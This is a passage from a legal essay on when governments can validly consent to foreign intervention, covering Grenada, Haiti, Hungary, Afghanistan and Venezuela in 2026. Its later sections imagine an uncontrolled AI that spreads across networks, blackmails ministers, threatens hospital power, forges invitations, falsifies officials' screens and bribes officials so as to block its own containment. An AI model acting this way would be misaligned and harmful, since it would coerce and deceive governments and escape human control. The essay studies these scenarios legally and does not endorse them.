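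The Council also kept seeking Haitian agreement, so its authorisation supplemented weak consent rather than replacing it. In its resolutions, it told the missions to work with the Haitian authorities, and in 2026 it noted the agreement on the force's legal status. A request, even from a disputed prime minister, probably made it easier for China and Russia to abstain.

Both authorised forces, however, stayed far below their planned size, while El Salvador sent more people in days on a much weaker legal basis. Lejtman (2026) reported in *EEUU revisa su apoyo a la ONU en Haití* that the United States was reconsidering its support for the UN in Haiti after the Salvadoran operations. Governments may stop asking for resolutions if they conclude that a phone call between two leaders works better.

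### If the Security Council is blocked

After a Security Council veto, an intervening state would have only the invitation and whatever support it could find elsewhere. The General Assembly cannot authorise force as the Council can, but it can say whom it regards as speaking for the inviting state. It can also act fairly quickly. It voted on Grenada eight days after the landings.

Support from a regional body may carry less weight. The body that endorsed the intervention in Grenada consisted largely of states that took part in it.

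An official with doubtful authority should also ask for less, and the intervening state should do less. Scoon could have made a fairly strong case for inviting a small police force to keep order while he formed a government. A surviving minister might be entitled to admit foreign engineers to a power station but not to let a foreign army take over the capital. No court has laid down such a sliding scale, but it follows from the International Law Commission's remark that the authority required depends on what the state is consenting to.

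### Article 9 and people who take over public functions

In a complete collapse, the people keeping essential services going may hold no office. Under Article 9 of the commission's articles on state responsibility, their conduct counts as an act of the state if they are in fact exercising governmental authority "in the absence or default of the official authorities" and the circumstances called for someone to exercise it.

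The rule grew out of an old idea in the law of war, that citizens may take up arms against an invader when no regular army is there. In a more recent example, Revolutionary Guards carried out immigration and customs checks at Tehran airport just after Iran's 1979 revolution. A claims tribunal held Iran responsible for their treatment of an American, even though the new state had not yet formally made them officials.

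The last condition keeps the rule from covering anyone who seizes power over a neighbourhood. Le Cour Grandmaison notes that Haiti's gangs hold territory and collect taxes. Both are functions of a government, but a state's breakdown does not call for gangs to extort money from shopkeepers.

Scoon and Henry did not need Article 9, because both held public office and their official acts were already acts of their states. The rule would matter for someone without an office, such as a retired engineer who takes charge of a city's water supply after an AI has disabled the ministry.

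Article 9 probably would not let the engineer invite foreign help. The article determines when a state must answer for harm, and the commission warned that its rules on attribution are separate from the rules on who can commit a state. Holding Iran responsible for the guards also protected the people they mistreated, whereas letting anyone who takes over a public function invite foreign forces would expose a collapsed state to intervention by its neighbours when it was least able to object.

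There is still an argument for a narrow extension. If the state must answer for how the engineer runs the waterworks, it seems odd to give no legal effect to her decision to let foreign specialists into the control room, since admitting them may be part of running the plant. The tribunal in the Savarkar case also accepted that a gendarme's conduct on the spot could express France's consent to something limited. On this reasoning, the engineer could perhaps admit a few specialists to the plant, but she could not let them cut off the national grid, and she certainly could not invite troops.

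### Who could speak for a paralysed government?

A state does not lose its right to ask for help when its government stops working. In Resolution 387 of 1976, on Angola, the Security Council called requesting assistance an "inherent and lawful right of every State". Kritsiotis, Corten and Fox (2023), in *Intervention and the Problematisation of Consent*, also recall that the newly independent Congo had hardly any effective government in 1960. The UN still sent troops at the request of its leaders. In an AI crisis, the difficulty would be finding someone entitled to exercise the right.

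The best person to request help is a successor who takes over under the constitution, such as a vice-president or speaker, because outsiders have little reason to question the request. But Haiti's line of succession failed because several offices were vacant at once, and a network failure could also disable a line of succession if every successor worked in the capital. A successor based elsewhere would still need a radio or satellite link that does not depend on the national network.

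If no successor can be reached, a surviving minister has the next best claim to invite help. International law presumes that the head of state, the head of government and the foreign minister can represent the state. Other ministers have a weaker claim outside their own departments. A health minister could probably accept foreign help in restoring hospital systems, and might go somewhat further if no colleague could be reached and none had objected. A joint invitation from several ministers would be more persuasive than one minister's, as the invitation from Henry's cabinet was more persuasive than Scoon's.

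Ambassadors may be the only officials with working telephones, since they can use another country's networks. They can pass on a request from home and help confirm that it is genuine. Their authority to make one themselves is doubtful, because under the law of treaties an ambassador normally needs specific powers to bind the state. An envoy's request also depends on the authority of whoever sent the envoy. When Juan Guaidó claimed to be Venezuela's interim president in 2019, his representative in Washington asked the US military for assistance, but President Nicolás Maduro still controlled the army. A government could reduce this doubt by giving its ambassadors written powers to admit a technical team if nobody at home answers.

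### The cost of delay

The procedures in both cases were too slow for an AI that spreads in hours. If Scoon asked for help on 23 October, the troops took two days to land. Haiti waited almost a year for a resolution and then nearly nine months for the first police to arrive. By then, an AI might have copied itself onto machines in dozens of countries.

While taking measures that need no consent, foreign governments could ask the highest official they can reach for permission to do something specific, such as isolating two named data centres for 12 hours. If the president or cabinet then became reachable and refused, the foreign team would have to stop. If they agreed, the team could continue on firmer authority.

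Waiting for consent from someone with clearer authority would make an intervention easier to defend, but it might also make the intervention much larger. A health minister might be able to admit ten engineers on the first morning. If the intervening state waited to hear from the president and the AI reached the power grid in the meantime, the state might need consent to a regional blackout, which the health minister could not give.

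## Venezuela in 2026, with Hungary and Afghanistan: governments under outside control

Grenada and Haiti had few officials left who could plausibly ask for foreign help. A foreign power can get around this by choosing who asks, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956 and in Afghanistan in 1979. Venezuela in 2026 is a harder case. The United States seized the president by force and then worked with his deputy, who already held office. The deputy's government has since agreed to American military operations in Venezuela.

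### Hungary: a request broadcast from Soviet territory

In late October 1956 an uprising brought Imre Nagy, a reformist communist, to power in Budapest. On 1 November he took Hungary out of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and appealed to the UN. János Kádár, one of his ministers, secretly left the capital that night and went to Moscow. Early on 4 November Soviet troops attacked Budapest. A radio station on Soviet territory announced that Kádár had formed a new government, which was asking the Soviet army for help.

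The request was invalid because Kádár had no authority to make it. He was abroad and controlled nothing, and the government in Budapest opposed the troops. Whether anyone had threatened him matters little, because even a willing collaborator cannot validly invite an army unless he speaks for the state. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution in the Security Council, and the same day the UN General Assembly voted 50 to 8, with 15 abstentions, to call on it to withdraw its troops.

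The smaller Soviet intervention of 24 October was no better documented. András Hegedüs, the prime minister whom Nagy replaced, signed the request for it several days later and backdated it.

Kádár ruled Hungary for more than thirty years. In May 1957 his government signed an agreement on the stationing of Soviet troops. Even if he was the effective ruler by then, the agreement could cover only the troops' continued presence, and those troops had put him in power.

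### Afghanistan: Soviet troops kill the leader who let them in

Afghanistan's communist government, which had taken power in a coup in April 1978, did ask repeatedly for Soviet troops in 1979 as a rebellion spread, but Moscow refused for months to send a large force. In September Hafizullah Amin overthrew the president, Nur Muhammad Taraki, and later had him killed. Amin also wanted Soviet help, and he accepted the units that began landing in Kabul in late December. On 27 December Soviet special forces stormed Amin's palace and killed him. Babrak Karmal, an exiled rival, announced by radio that he had taken over and appealed for Soviet aid.

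Moscow relied on the Afghan government's requests and on a friendship treaty of December 1978. But Amin had not agreed to an attack on himself, so the assault went far beyond his consent. Karmal also appealed for help, but the assault had put him in office. If his appeal counted as consent, an invader could make any invasion lawful by installing a leader who approved of it. In January 1980 the General Assembly voted 104 to 18, with 18 abstentions, to deplore the armed intervention and call for foreign troops to leave.

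Karmal's diplomats nevertheless kept Afghanistan's seat at the UN. Other states can accept that a government represents its country and still reject its claim that it invited the army protecting it.

### Two presidents in 2019

In January 2019 the United States recognised Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's opposition-controlled legislature, as president in place of Nicolás Maduro. According to *Corporate Coup*, a book hostile to that policy, the United States had never recognised a new government before the leadership had actually changed. Maduro kept control of the territory, the ministries and the army.

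In 2026 the United States did almost the opposite. It dealt with the officials already running the state instead of the opposition, which accused Maduro of stealing the 2024 election.

### The capture of Maduro and the acting presidency

On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Caracas, captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and took them to New York to face drug and weapons charges. At least 47 members of the Venezuelan security forces and 32 Cuban military personnel died, according to *Aftermath of US intervention*, part of a country report by the European Union's asylum agency.

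President Donald Trump said that the United States would "run the country" until there could be a "safe, proper and judicious transition". According to the University of Navarra's *States as protectors and violators of human rights* (2026), he described the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, as a partner willing to cooperate. On 7 January his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced a three-phase plan of stabilisation, recovery and transition.

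The National Assembly swore Rodríguez in as acting president on 5 January. She rejected what she called an illegitimate military aggression, and on the same day Venezuela's diplomats asked the Security Council to condemn it. Within weeks her government was cooperating closely with Washington. The two countries restored diplomatic relations on 5 March, after a seven-year break, and Trump recognised her as president three days later. In May her government approved an American military exercise in which helicopters flew low over Caracas, according to WSWS (2026), a socialist news site strongly critical of the United States.

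On 12 June the US military killed Héctor Guerrero Flores, the leader of the criminal gang Tren de Aragua, inside Venezuela. The American commander thanked Venezuela's security forces, and the Venezuelan government called the strike "a combined operation", according to Just Security's *Key Questions on U.S. Killing Tren de Aragua Leader Inside Venezuela* (2026).

*EE. UU. espera que Delcy Rodríguez deje vacante la presidencia en 2027* (La Verdad, 2026) reports that by late October Washington was backing a roadmap under which Venezuela would renew its supreme court and electoral authority, and Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant in 2027. Three days after that report, she promised elections but set no date. She argued that only someone with deep knowledge of the Venezuelan state could lead the process (MercoPress, *I am the right person*, 2026). When *The New Yorker* asked whether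 she would run, she answered "I don't know" (Mann, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*, 2026).

### The argument that the cooperation is void

An opinion article carried by Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, calls Venezuela's cooperation "null and void" because the United States obtained it through military intervention, threats and economic pressure. Among its evidence is a leaked recording in which Venezuelan officials describe a fifteen-minute ultimatum from US forces to comply or die. Nobody has authenticated the recording, so it is weak evidence.

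The public evidence is better. The US government had just shown what it could do to a Venezuelan president. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, pointed out that when Trump promised to run the country, he also threatened to use force again on a much larger scale. Trump also repeatedly said that "we're in charge".

Rafael Ramírez, a former Venezuelan foreign minister and harsh critic of both governments, describes the financial arrangements in *“The Venezuela Model” and the New US Doctrine* (2026). Revenue from Venezuelan oil goes into a fund that Trump created by executive order, at first through an account in Qatar and later through American accounts administered by the State Department. Venezuela had exported more than 110 million barrels on these terms by April. Ramírez says it is not known how much of the money has returned to the country. He calls the relationship "tutelage" and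 says US oil companies drafted the law, passed in a single day in January, that reopened the industry to private companies.

Just Security's questions are more cautious about the June strike. They say that Venezuela's active collaboration appears to be consent under Article 20 of the articles on state responsibility, but ask on what basis Washington believes the agreement was free from coercion, given the attack, the removal of the president and the later pressure. Crootof raises the same doubt in her Just Security article on Latin America.

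### The reply that Rodríguez governs

Rodríguez was already vice-president when she took over, whereas Kádár and Karmal arrived with foreign armies. The structure of Maduro's government stayed in place under her. An outside power that wanted a puppet would more likely have chosen someone without supporters.

She has also used the powers of the office. In March she dismissed the long-serving defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, and replaced several senior commanders, six other ministers and Venezuela's ambassador to the UN. The new defence minister, Gustavo González López, was a former intelligence chief still under US sanctions. His appointment despite the sanctions suggests that she chose him herself, though Washington may not have minded.

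Her government conducts Venezuela's diplomacy, and the United States treats her as head of state. US recognition is weak evidence that she governs, because the United States relies on her consent. The appointments at home are better evidence of whether she does.

Some of the cooperation may also have suited her. Atlantic Council's *The recent US-Venezuelan strike on Tren de Aragua’s leader will reverberate* says Caracas "decided to comply" with American security demands, after years in which Maduro's government worked with criminal groups. The opposition leader, María Corina Machado, also supported the June strike, so a freely elected government might have agreed to it. According to Ramírez, US interior secretary Doug Burgum said the Venezuelans offered concessions on oil before anyone asked, which could be evidence of either eagerness or fear.

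Ramírez also mentions claims by Trump, the head of the CIA and Russia's UN ambassador that senior Venezuelans helped with the raid. If that is true, those officials acted willingly, but their help would not make the raid lawful, because subordinates cannot invite a foreign army to seize the president they serve.

The reply is convincing against the charge that Rodríguez is a figurehead, but it is much weaker against the charge of coercion, because a government with real powers can still give in to a threat.

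### Coercion under Articles 51 and 52

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties separates threats against a person from threats against a state. Under Article 51, a state's consent to a treaty has no legal effect if it was obtained by coercing the state's representative through acts or threats against that person. Blackmail over a private secret could be enough. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if it was obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The Czechoslovak president Emil Hácha faced both kinds of coercion in Berlin in March 1939. German leaders pressed him through the night and threatened to bomb Prague until he signed his country over to German protection.

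Neither article requires the foreign power to control the government. Hácha was still the president, and the treaty rules exist largely to protect people in his position. Kádár and Karmal, by contrast, may have been willing but had no independent authority to request intervention.

Article 52 does not cover ordinary economic pressure. At the conference that adopted the convention, a group of Asian, African and Latin American states proposed extending the article to economic and political pressure, but Western states objected, and the conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning such pressure. The Common Dreams article therefore goes too far in treating sanctions as enough to void Venezuela's cooperation. But Ramírez reports that a US naval blockade preceded the raid. Blockading a country's ports is a use of force, so pressure that depended on the blockade is much closer to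 what Article 52 covers.

The convention applies only to written treaties, and Venezuela may have agreed to the June strike by phone. But the International Law Commission treats the convention's rules on defective consent as guidance for consent under Article 20, so the same tests should apply to that agreement. The tests don't apply to the oil law, even if Venezuela passed it under duress, because it is a domestic statute and not an agreement with another state.

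Someone would still have to show that coercion produced the particular consent. This is easiest for what Rodríguez accepted in the first days of January, when the threat of another attack was explicit. By June, relations had resumed and she had reshaped her government. The threat could still have been decisive, but she also had her own reasons to get rid of a gang leader. The public evidence does not show which mattered more.

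Because of that uncertainty, it matters who bears the burden of proof. Corten's presumption in favour of an official government's invitation makes sense when the inviter and the intervening state have been at peace. It is hard to justify when the intervening state attacked the inviter a few months earlier. In that case, the intervening state should have to show that the inviter could have refused safely.

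Under Article 45 of the convention, a state that goes along with a treaty after learning the facts can lose the right to complain of error or fraud, but not of coercion. A state that wants to keep a coerced agreement must in effect agree to it again once it is free. A later Venezuelan government could therefore repudiate what Rodríguez accepted under threat, however long she had complied with it. In practice, though, a government still under threat is unlikely to invoke the rule.

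### What lawyers condemned in January

The Institute of International Law (2026) declared on 18 January that the raid violated the bans on aggression and intervention, Venezuela's right to control its natural resources and the inviolability of heads of state. It rejected self-defence as a justification, because there had been no armed attack, and also rejected the fight against drug trafficking. It added that condemning the operation did not legitimise Venezuelan authorities accused of unlawful acts.

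The declaration addresses the raid but not the later cooperation. It still supports part of the coercion argument, because Article 52 applies only to force that violates the Charter's principles. If the Institute is right that the raid violated those principles, anyone challenging an agreement from those weeks needs to prove only that the force, or the threat of more, produced the agreement.

A group of international lawyers that included Corten also argued, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Statement of International Law Scholars on the United States Military Aggression* (2026), that all states have a duty not to recognise as lawful a situation created by aggression, and not to help maintain it. They applied the duty to the American actions and did not discuss Rodríguez's presidency. Extending it to her presidency would be awkward, because Venezuelans need passports and somebody has to represent the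 country at the UN, so other governments must deal with whoever runs the ministries. They could do so and still refuse to treat her approval as a legal basis for American strikes.

### Puppet sovereigns

*Puppet Sovereigns and Occupation by Proxy* (Vishchyk and Pizzi, 2026) discusses the possibility that a foreign power could occupy a country by controlling a local government that was previously legitimate. Lawyers who write about puppet governments usually mean a body that a foreign power has created, such as a separatist administration dependent on a neighbour's army.

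Territory is occupied when a hostile foreign power actually exercises authority over it without valid consent. If the foreign power does so through a local government, that government's invitation is close to the occupier giving itself permission. Article 47 of the Fourth Geneva Convention already guards against a version of this by providing that people in occupied territory do not lose their protection because the local authorities have made an agreement with the occupier.

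In Iraq in 2003, by contrast, the Coalition Provisional Authority governed the country openly, and Security Council Resolution 1483 named the United States and Britain as occupying powers (Chinnappa, 2019, *The United States and the Coalition Provisional Authority*). Observers therefore did not have to infer foreign control from the behaviour of Iraqi ministers.

To apply the idea to Venezuela, one would have to show that control over a government can replace an army on the ground, the usual sign of an occupation, and that Washington makes Caracas's decisions. Trump's statements suggest that it does, but he may be exaggerating when he boasts of running the country, and Rodríguez's appointments suggest that it does not. The evidence seems to me stronger for coercion than for occupation.

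### Telling pressure, dependence and control apart

An outside power puts a government under pressure when it makes refusal damaging but leaves the government able to refuse. Crootof reports that the US Defense Department intended to press Honduras and Mexico to accept American forces. Guatemala agreed in May 2026 to a partnership against organised crime, then denied that it had allowed American strikes on its soil. Consent given under pressure is normally valid, unless the pressure includes an unlawful threat of force.

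A dependent government needs an outside power's money or protection to survive, so it has fewer real options. Dependence does not by itself invalidate consent, or many poor and war-torn states could never validly ask for help. A dependent government can also keep more freedom to act than outsiders expect. The United States once took charge of the Dominican Republic's revenues, but local politicians found other sources of money and the country's politics stayed fragmented, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In 1916 Washington resorted to a full military occupation, which it would hardly have needed if holding the revenues had given it control.

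When an outside power controls a government, the outside power makes the decision and the government announces it. The invitation should not count, whether the officials are frightened or enthusiastic, because it is not the host state's own decision. No single fact proves control, but several kinds of evidence are relevant.

| Evidence | What would suggest control | Venezuela in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
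| Refusals | The government refuses nothing important, or gives way after a warning | Rodríguez has set no election date, but Washington's own plan put the transition last |
| Appointments | The outside power picks ministers and commanders | She chose a defence minister who was under US sanctions |
| Money | Outsiders decide what the government may spend | Oil revenue goes into accounts that the State Department administers |
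| Announcements | Decisions first become public in the foreign capital | Rubio announced the plan for the transition, and Trump announced the June strike |
| Threats | Force stands ready to punish a refusal | Explicit in January, harder to trace by June |
| Diplomacy | Officials cannot criticise the outside power or deal freely with others | Venezuela asked the Security Council to condemn the raid, then moved close to Washington |

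A government's refusals are the best evidence of whether it decides for itself, especially when it has something to lose by refusing. If Rodríguez turned down an American strike and stayed in office, her agreement to the next one would be much more credible. The roadmap for 2027 may provide another test, since it calls for her to give up power. Financial dependence is easier to document but is weaker evidence of outside control, because a government can depend on a foreign account and still decide for itself whom to arrest or appoint.

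On this evidence, Venezuela looks heavily dependent and, at least in January, coerced, but not fully controlled. If so, Rodríguez could still speak for Venezuela in general, but her consent to particular American operations would be in doubt.

### When a controlled government seems to have changed its mind

Rodríguez's government condemned the United States in January and praised its cooperation in June. The change could have come from fear, a bargain to stay in office, or a sincere belief that the old policy had failed. Observers can at least investigate the cause, because the United States was visible as the outside power. It sent aircraft and envoys, and its president spoke repeatedly about what he was doing.

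An AI that coerced a government might leave far less evidence of its control. Suppose a cabinet asks a neighbouring state on Monday to help disconnect an AI that nobody controls. On Wednesday the cabinet cancels the request and explains that its own engineers are handling the problem. The engineers may have succeeded, or the AI may have threatened to expose two ministers' secrets or cut off a hospital's power. In either case, the same officials would cancel the request in the same form and give the same explanation.

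Most of the evidence in the table would be of little use, because the AI would not need a foreign bank account or its own choice of defence minister. It could also let the cabinet refuse it on a dozen matters that did not affect its survival. The neighbour might compare the cabinet's explanation with technical data from the affected networks, but the cabinet has just withdrawn its access to them.

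The law on coercion also applies unevenly to an AI. Article 51 does not specify who must threaten the representative, so an AI's blackmail of a minister could invalidate consent by analogy. Article 52 requires force that violates the Charter's principles, but the Charter's ban on force binds states. If an AI that no state directs cut off the hospital's power to make the cabinet invite a particular foreign force, lawyers would have to stretch Article 52 to cover it, or treat it as a threat against the ministers themselves.

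The neighbour could ask the ministers to confirm the cancellation in person, in a room without electronic devices. This would expose a forgery. But ministers who believed the AI would carry out its threat would probably confirm the cancellation there too.

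## When the AI influences the government that gives or refuses consent

An AI could corrupt a government's consent without threatening anyone. It could fake a request for intervention, mislead the official who makes it, or supply information that officials depend on and cannot check. Scams, experiments and ordinary administration offer some evidence for each. None of this evidence shows an AI capturing a government, because in every case described here people either ran the deception or chose the system and could have switched it off.

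### Faking the request

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The fake was crude, with a head that did not quite fit the body. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky quickly posted a real one to deny it. He could do so because he was free and still had internet access, which might not be true of a president in an AI crisis.

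A 2025 impersonation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio is closer to a false invitation, because the impostor approached other governments privately. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that in mid-June someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. The impostor then contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, and left voicemails for at least two. The State Department thought the impostor was using AI-generated text and voice messages to get information or access to accounts. It warned all its embassies and consulates on 3 July, according to Fortune (2025), more than two weeks after the account appeared.

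Criminals have since used similar fakes in live conversation. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise* (Beltran, 2026) describes an AI imitation of Singapore's prime minister that joined a Zoom call, thanked the victim for his time and helped to take US$3.8 million from him. In August 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, reportedly exchanged messages with someone posing as the White House chief of staff (Associated Press, *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official*, 2026). The impostor may not have used AI, but the episode suggests that even a head of government can mistake a stranger for a close ally's senior official.

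Fakes can also cast doubt on genuine requests. In the same month, pro-Kremlin channels circulated AI-generated videos of two Ukrainian lawmakers calling for surrender, which drew about 130,000 views in two weeks. gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026) argues that such clips can weaken trust in the same people's later, genuine statements. An AI that wanted to keep foreign engineers out might therefore send the neighbours several clumsy forged requests so that they would ignore the real one when it came.

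### Misleading a real official

The best evidence on persuasion comes from three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a language model instructed to change their mind, and then rated it again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues.

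The most persuasive setup moved opinion by 15.9 points on average compared with a control group, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Roughly 30% of the factual claims in the most persuasive setup were inaccurate.

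These are large effects for one short conversation, but the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. A minister deciding whether to admit foreign engineers would have advisers and rivals, and a reputation to protect. She might also consult the same AI every day for years, which no experiment of this kind has tested. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the results may understate what current models can do.

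Stix and colleagues warn that future AI systems could manipulate poorly informed users into giving the systems more permissions. They pay particular attention to high-stakes settings such as critical infrastructure and the military. An invitation to intervene is different because it authorises a foreign state rather than the AI system, and more people would normally have to approve it.

### Officials who cannot check their systems

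Officials can come to depend on an AI system even if it never deceives them. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit claims for review. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who reviewed these claims received no information about why the model had given them a high risk score. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Harsh laws and human prejudice caused much of the harm, but the case shows that officials can act for years on outputs they cannot explain.

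Political leaders also consult AI systems directly. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often used ChatGPT and a French rival, Le Chat, for a second opinion. This is weak evidence of dependence, because a second opinion is easy to ignore.

Albania has gone further, at least in appearance. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a "minister" that would take charge of public procurement and keep it free of corruption. AKSHI, the agency that shut down the government's networks during the 2022 cyberattack, had developed Diella with Microsoft, originally to help people use government services online. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human remained accountable, and nobody gave Diella the power to speak for Albania abroad.

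In October 2025 Rama announced a less noticed plan that may matter more for consent. Each of his party's 83 members of parliament would get an AI assistant that would record sessions and brief them on any they missed. Legislators who learned what had happened in parliament only from such a system would struggle to notice if it left something out.

An AI can influence a country's politics without any state breaking the law. *Algorithmic Foreign Influence* (Toma, 2025) gives the example of Kenya in 2022, where TikTok's recommendation system spread ethnic hate speech before an election, although researchers found no foreign government behind it. Toma points out that the ban on intervention assumes an intention to coerce and a responsible state. He proposes a new legal category, based on a system's effects across borders, that would place duties on its developers and operators.

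That proposal might work for disclosure rules, but it would be a poor test of consent. Most governments use foreign software, and if its influence were enough to invalidate their decisions, few of their invitations would be safe from challenge. The existing law on defective consent has more specific tests for what went wrong.

### An invitation based on an error

Suppose an AI has spread through a country's energy ministry and controls the screens officials use to monitor the national networks. The screens falsely show a dangerous infection at a university computing centre, where engineers are tracking the AI. The cabinet asks a neighbouring state to send a team to disconnect the centre.

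Under Article 48 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state can invoke an error about a fact or situation that it assumed to exist when it agreed, if that assumption was an essential basis of its consent. The cabinet's mistake seems to qualify, because it almost certainly would not have asked anyone to disconnect a computing centre it knew was uncompromised.

Such a claim of error has little precedent. Almost all recorded cases of error concern geography, and most of those concern maps, according to the commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966). But the rule is broad enough to cover this claim, because it applies even if only one side was mistaken, whatever the cause. The cabinet would not have to prove that the AI meant to deceive it, since a malfunctioning monitoring system could cause the same error.

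A state cannot plead error if its own conduct contributed to the mistake or if the circumstances should have alerted it, and this exception to the rule could defeat many claims about AI. The exception comes from the International Court of Justice's 1962 judgment on the temple of Preah Vihear, in which Thailand tried to reject a map it had long accepted. The court's version also barred a state that "could have avoided" its error, but the commission left those words out because they would have made the rule almost useless.

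That omission helps a government that an AI has deceived, because sending someone to look would nearly always have revealed the deception. But a government weakens its case if it depends on an AI carelessly. If the ministry's own technicians had warned that the screens were unreliable, for example, the cabinet was on notice and would probably lose its claim.

Article 48 covers mistakes of fact but not of law. If an AI wrongly told a minister that the constitution let her invite foreign forces alone, she would have to show that the breach of her country's law was manifest. The article also does not cover bad judgement. If an AI used accurate facts to convince the cabinet that disconnecting the centre was worthwhile, the consent would be valid even though the AI had shaped the decision. This seems right, because ministers also listen to lobbyists, generals and allies, and other states could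 never rely on an invitation if skilled persuasion made it void.

Consent given in error stands until the mistaken state objects, and the state loses its right to object if it learns the truth and carries on as before. A successful objection makes the agreement void from the start, but Article 69 protects acts the other side performed in good faith before the objection. If the neighbour's engineers disconnected the computing centre on Monday and the cabinet discovered the truth on Tuesday, the engineers would have to stop, but Monday's work would not become unlawful for that reason alone. If the cabinet had also asked them to clean the ministry's servers, that part of the agreement might survive, provided the two tasks were separable.

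### Fraud and bribery by an AI that acts for no state

Article 49 covers fraud, but only "the fraudulent conduct of another negotiating State". In the example, the AI acts for no state and the neighbour also believed the false screens, so the cabinet could not plead fraud, even if the deception looked deliberate.

The commission observed that a fraudulent misrepresentation causing an essential error would fall under the article on error anyway, but it kept fraud separate because fraud destroys the trust between the parties. The distinction matters because only Article 48, on error, excludes a state that contributed to its own mistake. A careless cabinet can therefore still plead fraud if another state tricked it, but may have no remedy if a stateless AI did.

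Whether the AI's deception counts as a state's conduct could therefore matter a great deal. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argues that a state which deploys an AI in cyber operations should answer for the reasonably foreseeable effects, even if nobody intended them. This would make it harder for a state to blame its software, but it would not fully settle whether there was fraud. The commission's definition of fraud covers "any false statements, misrepresentations or other deceitful proceedings", but the commission had deliberate deception in mind. If the neighbour's AI negotiating assistant had invented the infection without its operators' knowledge, the cabinet would have a good claim of error and only an arguable claim of fraud.

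The neighbour's officials might also have noticed that the screens were wrong and said nothing, because they wanted their engineers inside the country. They would have made no false statement, but accepting an invitation they knew was based on a falsehood looks like a deceitful proceeding, and they could hardly claim to have acted in good faith.

The gap is wider for bribery. Under Article 50, a state can disown consent that another negotiating state obtained by corrupting its representative, directly or indirectly. The commission stressed that the bribe must be traceable to that other state. If an AI with access to money paid a minister to invite a particular foreign team, Article 50 would not apply. The articles on error and coercion would not apply either, because the minister would be neither mistaken nor afraid.

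There are two ways around the requirement that the bribe come from the other state. If a cabinet decided together and the other ministers relied on the bribed minister's false report, the state could plead error. A tribunal could also relax the requirement for consent given outside a treaty. In 2001 the commission listed corruption among the defects of such consent without repeating that requirement, though it referred readers to the treaty rules for guidance.

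A good reason for the strict rule is that a state that has behaved honestly should be able to rely on what a foreign minister tells it. One compromise would protect the neighbour until it learned of the bribe, then require it to seek fresh consent.

### Threats with no state behind them

Coercion of an official is different because Article 51 does not specify who must make the threat. Distefano (2009), in *Article 51 Coercion of a Representative of a State*, concludes that the source is irrelevant and could be a third state, an international organisation or private individuals of any nationality. An AI is none of these, and states were not thinking of software when they adopted the convention in 1969. But the rule exists because a frightened official expresses someone else's will instead of the state's, and this is equally true when the threat comes from a machine. If an AI blackmailed a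 minister, her consent would probably have no legal effect, and her government would not have to object.

Article 51 requires that the threat affect the official personally, for instance through her family, her career or a secret. Distefano explains that threats against the country fall under Article 52, which is hard to apply to an AI that no state directs. Neither article might therefore cover a threat to cut off the power to every hospital, unless the official had a relative in one. It would be strange for blackmail over an affair to invalidate an invitation when a threat to thousands of patients would not. For consent outside treaties, a tribunal could avoid this result by relying on the general requirement that a state consent freely.

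Article 51 also requires fear, so flattery, persuasion and habit do not count as coercion, however effective they are. A minister who repeats whatever her AI tells her still knows what she is signing, unlike the envoy imagined by the nineteenth-century jurist Johann Bluntschli, who was too drunk or deranged to know what he was doing. Bluntschli thought that such an envoy's signature did not bind the state, but the Vienna Convention contains no separate rule on incapacity.

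Coercion is harder to judge when a group makes the decision and only some of its members are threatened. In the late eighteenth century, foreign troops surrounded the Polish parliament to make it approve the partition of the country, and everyone in the chamber faced the same threat. An AI might blackmail only two of fifteen ministers. Distefano finds no settled rule on how many members must be under threat for a body's decision to count as coerced, and suggests that some minimum proportion is necessary. A better test might be whether the threatened ministers' votes or advice decided the result.

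### Looking behind a refusal

Suppose instead that the neighbour detects the AI first and offers to send engineers. The cabinet's screens show false information, so it sees nothing wrong and declines. Under current law the engineers must stay out, because even if the refusal were set aside, the state would still not have consented. Only the state that made an error can invoke it, so the neighbour cannot rely on the cabinet's mistake.

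The argument for a different rule is that such a refusal protects the AI. If other states have to accept it, the AI in effect has a veto over its own containment, and people in several countries may suffer as a result. An old argument about captive kings gives this some support. Francis I of France signed the Treaty of Madrid in 1526 as a prisoner of the Emperor Charles V, and France never carried it out. The jurist Hugo Grotius later reasoned that a people cannot have meant its ruler to exercise sovereignty while he was not free. By analogy, a cabinet that sees only what an AI shows it is not really exercising the state's sovereignty. But Grotius's reasoning only justifies releasing a state from a promise, not allowing another state to send people in.

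The risk of abuse is a strong argument against investigating why a government refused. A powerful state could claim that any government that turned it down was under an AI's influence, and since most governments now use AI for advice, it could always find some evidence. A government may also have sensible reasons for refusing, such as distrust of the intelligence services of the state offering to intervene. The International Law Commission regarded it as inadmissible interference for one government to question how another had handled a treaty under its own constitution. Investigating where ministers get their beliefs would be even more intrusive.

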